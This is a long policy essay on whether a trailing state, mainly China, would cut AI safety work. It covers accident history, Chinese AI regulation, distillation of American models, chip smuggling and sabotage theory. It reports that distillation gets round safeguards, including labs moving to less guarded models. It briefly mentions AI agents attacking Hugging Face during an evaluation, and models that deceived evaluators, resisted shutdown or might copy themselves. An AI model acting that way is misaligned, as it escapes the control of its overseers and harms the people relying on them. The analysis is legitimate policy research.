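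Openness made more difference to what happened after accidents. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve-gas trial. The press and Congress investigated, and within two years Congress had restricted open-air tests. At Sverdlovsk, officials blamed the anthrax deaths on tainted meat, so nobody could publicly ask about filters. Secrecy can also spread danger to other programs. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, burned to death in an oxygen-rich Soviet chamber. The Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986, so NASA couldn't learn from it before the Apollo 1 fire. However, NASA already knew of fires in American oxygen chambers and might have ignored this one too.

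### Chinese catch-up programs

Chinese programs are a better guide than Soviet ones to how Chinese officials behave today, and the programs' record is mixed. High-speed rail is the worst of the well-known civilian cases. China opened its first line for trains running at 350 kilometers per hour in 2008, more than 40 years after Japan's first bullet trains. Liu Zhijun, the railways minister, pushed for fast construction until he was dismissed for corruption in February 2011. His ministry built the network, ran the trains and supervised their safety.

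On 23 July 2011, one train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring more than 170. Lightning had damaged signaling equipment, which then showed a clear track. Investigators later found serious design flaws in the equipment and blamed the ministry for allowing its use without proper checks. In the first days, workers buried part of the wreckage at the site, and huge numbers of people complained about this online before censors could catch up.

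The government then ordered inspections, cut speeds and froze new projects for a time. In 2013 it abolished the ministry and separated the regulator from the company that runs the trains. The network has since grown to more than 45,000 kilometers without another disaster on that scale. Germany began high-speed service 17 years before that first Chinese line and had a worse accident in 1998, when a broken wheel derailed a train at Eschede and killed 101 people.

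China was more cautious with nuclear power. In March 2011 it had about 13 reactors in operation, against 104 in the United States, and was building more than any other country. Five days after the Fukushima accident, the State Council suspended approvals of new plants and ordered inspections. Approvals resumed only after 19 months, under stricter standards, and officials kept new plants away from inland rivers for years afterward. Nobody had died in a Chinese reactor accident, so the government was reacting to another country's failure. American regulators licensed two reactors in February 2012, while China's suspension was still in effect.

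The C919 airliner is another program that ran late instead of cutting its tests short. The state-owned company COMAC planned to deliver it in 2016, but Chinese regulators didn't certify it until September 2022. Boeing's competing 737 MAX reached airlines in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some of the C919's delay came from technical difficulty rather than caution. COMAC also needed passengers to trust the aircraft and hoped foreign regulators would approve it, so the program faced something close to market pressure.

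China's military programs also show both risk-taking and patience. In October 1966, two years after its first nuclear test, China launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead almost 900 kilometers over its own territory. The warhead exploded on target and the test killed nobody, but a failure in flight could have been catastrophic. The military-run human spaceflight program was much more patient. It flew four uncrewed ships before sending up Yang Liwei in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin's flight. It lost no astronauts in the next two decades.

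### The cases together

| Program | How far behind | Who set the pace | What it skipped | Harm | The leader in the same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, from 1948 | About 4 years in nuclear weapons | Stalin and Beria | Waste storage, protection of workers | 124,000 people exposed along the Techa | Hanford released 740,000 curies of iodine |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | Fewer modern long-range missiles | Khrushchev and Nedelin | Draining the rocket before repairs | Fewer than 80 to 126 dead | Titan II silo fire in 1965, 53 dead |
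| Soyuz 1, 1967 | About 1.5 years in docking | Party leaders | A successful uncrewed flight | 1 dead | Apollo 1 fire, 3 dead |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Not behind | Military managers | A filter, and a note in the log | At least 66 dead | The United States had ended its program |
| High-speed rail, 2011 | Over 40 years after Japan | Railways minister | Proper checks of signaling | 40 dead | No passenger deaths in crashes of Japan's bullet trains |
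| Nuclear power, 2011 | 13 reactors against 104 | State Council | Nothing known; it paused for 19 months | No known deaths | The United States licensed two reactors |
| C919, 2008–2022 | About 35 years after the Airbus A320 | COMAC, with a target of 2016 | Nothing known; it ran six years late | No crashes before certification | 737 MAX crashes, 346 dead |

The table lists several disasters in trailing programs, but it has the same selection bias as the record of trailing companies, because trailing programs that hurt nobody get little attention. A fair comparison would need a list of all trailing and leading programs to calculate what share of each group had a serious accident, and no such list exists.

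Trailing states can also seem more accident-prone because each race has one leader but often several followers. Suppose a historian studies 30 trailing programs and ten leading ones, and every program has the same 20% chance of a serious accident. On average, the trailing programs would have six accidents and the leading ones two. Three-quarters of the accidents would come from trailing states, even though trailing made no difference. Secrecy biases the list of accidents in the other direction, because some governments may have hidden theirs.

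The four Soviet cases also come from one political system, which took large risks with its people whether it was behind or ahead, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

With those limits, the record supports Sagan more than Waltz on safety work. States had accidents in programs they considered vital, and their officials often knew of the danger beforehand. The record gives much less support to the argument from trailing companies. Leaders had comparable accidents in the same years, and several trailing programs slowed down when they could have hurried. Deadlines and secrecy seem to have mattered more than the gap between leading and trailing programs. Both can also affect companies, which is some evidence that company behavior carries over to states, but a government can impose them on a leading program as easily as on a trailing one.

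A wider gap could still make things worse indirectly if it led a government to set harsher deadlines or move its labs into a secret program. Whether that happens in China depends on who controls AI there.

### Who decides on frontier AI in China

Sheehan says in *Who Should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that ministries write most Chinese AI policy, but the Communist Party bodies above them hold the power. He warns that outsiders can see little of the rivalries inside the system, so any description of it is partly informed guesswork.

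The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi. Ding Xuexiang, who sits with Cai on the party's seven-man top committee, chairs a separate commission on science and technology, which the party created in 2023. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, describes its creation as part of Xi's tighter command over science. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy between ministries.

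Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the "alarming gap" with the United States led China's top leaders to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. This is apparently why they gave the planning agency its coordinating role. In the same year, they moved some authority over data from the CAC to a new agency tasked with promoting the use of data.

This is the most direct evidence that trailing in AI has changed how the Chinese state behaves, and it fits Allison's bureaucratic model closely because the gap strengthened officials who favored growth. But the controls that were relaxed were mostly a campaign against technology companies and rules about political content, and relaxing those is not the same as doing less safety work. Over about the past two years, while China was still behind, the CAC has widened its attention to include cyberattacks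 and loss of human control.

Security agencies have a separate role in AI policy. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, helps test systems for weaknesses that hackers could use. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and called for stronger AI security. A security minister has reason to describe the American lead as a threat, and his warning could support either better defenses or a faster Chinese program.

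Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the military's own groups for finding useful commercial technology and connecting it with military users. They have done this since 2018 under the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the military, and seem to have kept working through recent purges of senior officers. Reports from the CAC and related security bodies are also likely to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi oversees those bodies.

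No Chinese agency has both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society finds the same weakness in the United States, where the center that knows most about testing depends on voluntary agreements with the labs. China's division of responsibility could let a dangerous system through if each agency assumes that another has checked it. It could also slow a reckless project, since planners, regulators and security officials can each object.

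So far, the leading Chinese labs are companies that the state steers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that taking them over could drive away engineers Beijing needs. It finds no evidence that the labs have been deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. By that measure, labs in the US, the leading state, are closer to a security bureaucracy than labs in China, the trailing one, and the Soviet cases are a poor match for how China develops AI today.

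The same article lists conditions under which Beijing would consider tighter control, including sanctions that threaten its access to compute, a military crisis, and evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Any of these could occur as the gap between the two countries grows. Beijing would probably begin with stricter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets compute, and might never need to seize a company. But those steps would make labs answer more to officials and less to customers, and if secrecy came with them, Chinese AI would begin to resemble the programs that had the worst accidents.

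### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

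No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump and Xi did issue a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but much clearer commitment.

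If Bessent's account is right, Xi accepted a limit on military AI in principle even though China was behind. He did so three days after the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. This fits Waltz's view that governments become careful when a mistake could start a war. But it is weak evidence for that view, because Xi gave up almost nothing by making the promise and Bessent had an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

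The agreement doesn't define which operations count as major or what a person has to do to be involved. An officer who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds might satisfy it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Neither government has described a way to check whether the other is keeping the promise. The agreement also doesn't cover how labs test or release their models.

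The officials who might follow up on the reported curb on military AI mostly handle trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue of this round in September as part of trade talks. Bessent had worked on the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, whose responsibilities are economic, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Later that month, the governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Xi, not He Lifeng, commands the Chinese military, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. An order from that commission listing the decisions that officers may not leave to a machine would be much better evidence of restraint than Bessent's interview.

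## Theft, copying and subsidy as other ways to catch up

A government that trails in AI has options besides rushing its own labs. It can copy the leader's models, get around export controls, fund projects that no investor would, or try to stop the leader. Skipping tests may save a Chinese lab a month per release. If copying saves it several months, cutting safety work looks less worthwhile, so a state with these options should need to cut it less than a company without them.

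That argument works only if copying replaces haste. In the earlier worked example, a capable laggard with E = 2 had a 5% chance of winning if careful and 30% if hasty, so it chose to be hasty. Suppose copying raises those chances to 20% and 32%, because haste adds little once the laggard has the leader's methods. Being careful is then worth −1.4 and being hasty −1.488, so the laggard chooses to be careful. But if copying adds 15 percentage points to both original chances, being careful is still worth −1.4 while being hasty is worth −1.12, so the laggard remains hasty.

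### The Soviet bomb and Soviet computers

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists thought they could design a better one. Yuli Khariton, who led the weapons laboratory, later wrote with Yuri Smirnov that the physicists copied the American bomb first because it was the surest way to show that the Soviet Union had one too. Their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, followed in 1951. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

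Copying a proven design made the first Soviet test less likely to fail, but it didn't protect the people living downstream from the Mayak plant. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, which spies couldn't supply. If anything, having a finished design put more pressure on the plant to hurry, since the lack of plutonium was now holding up the bomb.

In computing, by contrast, copying gave the Soviet Union usable machines but kept it years behind, since each copy began with a machine that IBM had already finished. In the late 1960s the government decided to base the Eastern bloc's mainframes on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, mainly because so many programs had already been written for IBM machines. The first copies went into production in 1972, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370. Soviet factories also had worse components, and the decision drew engineers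 away from original designs such as the BESM-6, a respected Soviet machine. The government tolerated the lag for two decades, which suggests that a copier can accept second place without becoming desperate.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab copy a model's abilities without seeing its code or weights. The lab sends the stronger model many tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most useful material is the model's step-by-step reasoning before it answers, which American labs try to hide. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models without permission.

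On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

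Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June the company told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it had attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges between May and July alone (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

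China's commerce ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law and threatened countermeasures, as The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reported. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder. Alibaba hadn't replied to their request for comment. DeepSeek gave a narrower denial in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its web training data contained some AI-written text.

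Outsiders can't check most of the American evidence, and some of it has problems. The agencies' advisory lists models that it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which could explain some entries but not the stated dates. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. K3 sometimes called itself Claude, but a model can pick that up from web pages.

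Chinese labs have probably used American models on a large scale without permission, since several companies and agencies report it in some detail. It is much less certain that distillation is the core of their work. Counting a lab's exchanges with a model measures how much the lab collected but not how much its own model improved. Anthropic also competes with these labs and cites distillation as a reason for export controls.

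Knowing about the copying also doesn't mean the Chinese government directed it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. This material included surveillance records from a user it believes was linked to the Chinese military, and requests from engineers working for a Chinese police bureau. A government in charge of the operation would be very unlikely to send such data to an American company. If Anthropic's account is right, it looks more like the companies were taking shortcuts with their customers' confidential data.

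The labs are still in a hurry even though they can copy. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Any lab with enough fake accounts can copy the same American model, so each has a reason to copy it before its Chinese rivals do. This is closer to the version of the worked example in which copying raises the chance of winning but hurrying is still worthwhile.

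### What happens to the safeguards

A model learns some safeguards in training, such as refusing to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Distillation can copy a refusal only if the saved conversations contain one, and conversations about coding seldom do. The American company's other safeguards, such as separate programs that screen questions and answers and staff who ban abusive accounts, are not part of the model, so distillation doesn't copy them.

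Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. It also reports from its own research that distillation can help produce dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memo of April 2026 claimed that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protections. It is easier to prove that a safeguard was not copied than that someone removed it on purpose, but the resulting model may be equally easy to misuse.

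A Just Security article argues that labs that copy a model avoid the original's safety costs as well as its computing and engineering costs. This weakens the idea that copying makes a follower safer. A lab that copies an ability may have it before anyone there has studied it, whereas a lab that develops it slowly has months to notice what it can do. The copier can still add its own safeguards, though whether Chinese labs do is a separate question. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that even leading American companies have "mixed success" in monitoring and preventing misuse.

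How carefully a leader guards its models affects what a follower can take. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because of the model's stronger safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, which they judged less well guarded. A trailing lab can therefore copy a dangerous ability from whichever leading lab protects it least.

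Countermeasures against copying may also create risks. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise American companies to alter the answers they give suspected copiers, or to switch those users to weaker models without telling them. That would make copying less useful, but a model trained on subtly altered answers might also fail in ways its makers don't expect. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* argues that the United States is unlikely to stop distillation. If it did, the estimates cited by 80,000 Hours imply that China's lag would roughly double, and a Chinese lab might then place more value on saving a month of testing.

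A thief could also steal a model's weights. The thief would then have the whole model, including its trained refusals, and could remove those with a little more training. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) called the methods of stealing AI "inherently escalatory" because in their most extreme form they need substantial help from China's security agencies. This matters for risk because a break-in by an intelligence service is a hostile act by a state, while a fake account breaks a company's terms of use.

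### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing power, typically by buying servers through a company in a third country and shipping them on to China. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

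Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was apparently legal until late 2026. A US rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data center that kept the chips and sold time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department said that supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

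The department changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a license if a data center anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can calculate. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is under 1% of the roughly 100,000 chips in the large American clusters that CSIS described. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so it should hinder the training of large models, which needs many connected chips, more than their everyday use, which companies can spread across separate data centers.

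Existing providers have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027, so the events of 2026 can't show how Chinese labs will respond. WilmerHale questions the rule's legal basis, since the department had asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

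National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the department now claims its 2023 rule had banned these rentals all along. If Washington can reinterpret old rules this way, Chinese officials have less reason to trust future supplies, which is the sort of pessimism Copeland warns about. The new limit also affects what outsiders can see. The owner of a data center in Malaysia keeps records of its customers and can cut them off, but nobody can easily track or cut off the users of smuggled chips inside China. If renters turn to smugglers, China will probably have less computing power in total, but more of it will be hidden.

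### State money

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied state-owned companies under socialism, introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A company has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect somebody, usually the state, to cover its losses. These managers worry less about costs because running out of money won't close the company.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 why a state finds it hard to refuse a failing project more money. Suppose a project needs 10 to start, and a bad one needs another 10 later and returns only 12 in total. Nobody should start a bad project, because it loses 8 overall. But once the first 10 is spent, spending another 10 returns 12, so the state does better to continue than to stop. Managers who know this can propose bad projects and expect to finish them.

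A soft budget, in which the state covers losses, removes the near-bankrupt owner's reason to gamble. It can also give engineers time for safety, as when state-owned COMAC ran six years late with the C919 airliner and survived. But it removes the pressure to close bad projects, including unsafe ones, and it doesn't ensure that the officials in charge want to take their time. China's railways ministry used its state money to build faster.

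China has committed large sums to chips and AI. Its national chip funds raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in May 2024. A separate AI fund was set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some provinces had begun to pay up to half the electricity bills of data centers that use Chinese chips. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering another 200 to 500 billion yuan for the chip industry. The three chip funds total about $95 billion, less than Meta alone expects to spend on AI infrastructure and similar items in 2026. That total excludes tax breaks, cheap loans and local subsidies, for which there is no reliable figure.

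State support doesn't always last. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017, planned to invest 128 billion yuan with the help of local officials. It never made a commercial chip and closed in 2021, which a fully soft budget would have prevented.

Most of this money goes to chips and data centers. The companies that build the models depend more on private money. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early work, and Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Subsidized computing lowers their costs, but they can't easily spend more than they earn or raise, and investors can pressure them as they do American labs. On this point, the record of American companies is a better guide to Chinese labs than to the Chinese state.

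### Turning down Nvidia's chips

Beijing has also refused some of the computing power it could legally buy. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet US rules, and officials then pressed companies not to buy it. In September the regulator told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the Financial Times reported. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding could no longer use foreign AI chips. In January 2026 Beijing told companies to hold off buying the better H200, but Reuters reported later that month that Beijing had let a few of the largest companies buy some.

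The official reason was security, and refusing may also have helped China bargain. The policy also has an economic logic, because Chinese chipmakers need customers to fund better products and write software for their chips. Suppose imports would supply 100 units of computing power a year for three years, after which Washington would cut them off and leave China with 20 a year. Protecting domestic chips would instead supply 40 in the first year and 20 more each year after that. Imports would supply more in total over three years (300 units against 180), but protection would supply more over five (400 against 340).

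With these invented figures, protection is worthwhile only if the contest lasts long enough, so Beijing is being patient, which the argument from trailing companies doesn't predict. But a patient state's policy can still leave its labs shorter of computing power and more hurried. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025 but returned to Nvidia's after technical failures.

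### Would a trailing state sabotage the leader?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a trailing state would attack a leader's AI project before accepting defeat. Schmidt once ran Google, and the other two have ties to xAI and Meta. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all.
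2. Its rivals would therefore rather disrupt the project than let it finish.
3. They could do so, because AI projects depend on large, visible data centers, on power and cooling, and on staff and software that spies can reach.
4. Each state knows this, so none can safely make a bid for sole control.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war, and say it already describes the position of the major powers. A state could begin with spying and covert tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centers. Their recommendations include building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond to a threatening project.

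If a trailing state can slow the leader down, it has less reason to cut safety work to speed itself up. But it would be trading the risk of accidents in its own labs for a risk of war.

Critics mostly attack the third and fourth steps. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival must act. Jason Ross Arnold adds that a government may not see a breakthrough coming. Satellites can be used to count data centers but not to detect a better training method, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many observers. A developer can also keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one site might only delay it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect information or a precise line, because a leading state may hold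 back if it thinks an attack is reasonably likely. That is true of deterrence in general, but a less clear line makes it more likely that one side attacks by mistake.

The argument's first step is doubtful as a description of China now. A government that treats AI as a useful industry and turns down good chips isn't likely to risk nuclear war over a training run. The argument is better read as a prediction of what Beijing might do if it came to share the beliefs of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

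There is little historical evidence that trailing states attack leaders in peacetime. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In both cases, states that were ahead attacked one that was behind. The best example in the other direction is the February 1943 raid on Vemork, where Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed the heavy-water equipment because the Allies feared that Germany led in the race for a bomb. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so the raid doesn't show that a trailing state would risk starting a war.

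The Soviet Union used a spy inside Los Alamos to copy the bomb, and it had good reason to leave the American project alone while it was still learning from it. The same should apply to China while its labs depend on American models for training data, because an attack that shut those models down would also cut off the data. Stopping distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, would remove that small reason for restraint.

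### Companies have most of these options too

Trailing American companies also have ways to catch up besides rushing. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with very large pay packages, on top of its investment in Scale AI. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and rehired its founders. Parent companies can also subsidize AI work. Google's search advertising pays for its AI, and SpaceX can now support xAI. None of these companies lacked ways to catch up, yet Google still released Bard against its reviewers' advice.

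Uber is an even closer test, because it had rich investors and a leading rival's engineer and still cut safety work. It trailed Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, when it bought a start-up in 2016 from Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google with about 14,000 confidential files. Waymo sued. Uber denied using the files but settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. The next month, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. According to the New York Times, Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600.

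This is one case, and Uber's carelessness may have had other causes. But it is hard to argue that theft and subsidy make states safer than companies when companies with similar advantages have cut corners anyway. The remaining differences are that a state can bomb a competitor's data center and can keep funding its effort to catch up after a company's owners would have stopped. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, handing it to the start-up Aurora along with a $400 million investment, while the Soviet Union kept copying IBM's machines until it collapsed.

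## A competitor that regulates its own labs

Uber could cut its own safety work to catch up with Waymo, but it couldn't decide how carefully other companies tested their cars. A government can decide how much safety work every lab on its territory must do.

Suppose two Chinese labs compete for a domestic prize worth 10. If both test their models thoroughly, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If only one skips the tests, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. Skipping also exposes a lab to accidents that reduce its payoff by 1 on average. Each lab does better by skipping whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival tests, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival skips. Both therefore skip and get 4, although each would get 5 if both tested. Neither lab can fix this alone, but a regulator can by making the tests compulsory.

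Compulsory tests solve the problem of racing only among China's own labs. They also delay all of those labs relative to American ones, so the government must decide, as a trailing firm would, whether to drop tests to catch up. A bad decision by the government is a larger error because it applies to every lab. If six labs each had an independent 30% chance of dropping their tests, the chance that all six would do so is less than one in a thousand. If one government decision with the same 30% chance covered all six, the chance would be 30%.

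The power to regulate could make a trailing state either safer or more dangerous than a trailing firm. China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and has been behind the whole time, so its record gives some evidence of how it uses that power.

### The rules of 2023 and the missing law

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have had to guarantee that their training data was accurate and that their models' answers were true. If a model produced forbidden content, its developer would have had three months to retrain it. The draft also set fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

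The final version came out in July, and six other agencies signed it, including the main economic planning agency. It required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and it no longer applied to research or to models not offered to the public in China.

This is the clearest case of Beijing loosening an AI rule while China was far behind, and it fits Sheehan's account of Chinese leaders alarmed by the gap. But China's economy was also recovering poorly from the pandemic, and companies and legal scholars had complained that nobody could guarantee a chatbot's accuracy, which would have been a reasonable objection even in a country that led the world in AI.

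Officials kept the political controls. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion still had to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and the CAC had registered 346 services by March 2025. A 2024 standard gives an idea of what the companies test for. A model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, and at least 90% of its ordinary answers have to be acceptable. Officials enforce these rules, and the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products within a few months during a 2025 campaign against AI misuse.

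A trailing state therefore accepted slower releases for something it valued, in this case mostly control over what people read. The rules address the dangers that worry AI safety researchers much less, mainly because they exempt research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the 2023 rules would not have covered a similar accident at a Chinese lab, although China's ordinary laws against hacking would.

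A general AI law could have filled that gap. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI, in which the state promises to support research and improve risk monitoring. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported.

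Beijing dropped the draft law in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded much of the world that China was catching up. That timing fits poorly with the view that falling behind leads China to loosen its rules.

### Loss of control, mostly on paper

Chinese documents on loss of control have become more detailed each year, but few are binding. The main series comes from TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

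The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its progress might outrun human foresight and control. China's planners, by contrast, have compared AI to the steam engine. The framework also sets out how to manage AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, operators should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. The framework also discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or resisted shutdown.

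All of this is advice, so a lab that ignores the framework breaks no law. The same document calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planners and the industry ministry went further by issuing joint guidelines on agents. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind. If Beijing adopts the standard while China is still behind, that will be the best evidence so far that a trailing state can tighten safety rules on its own labs.

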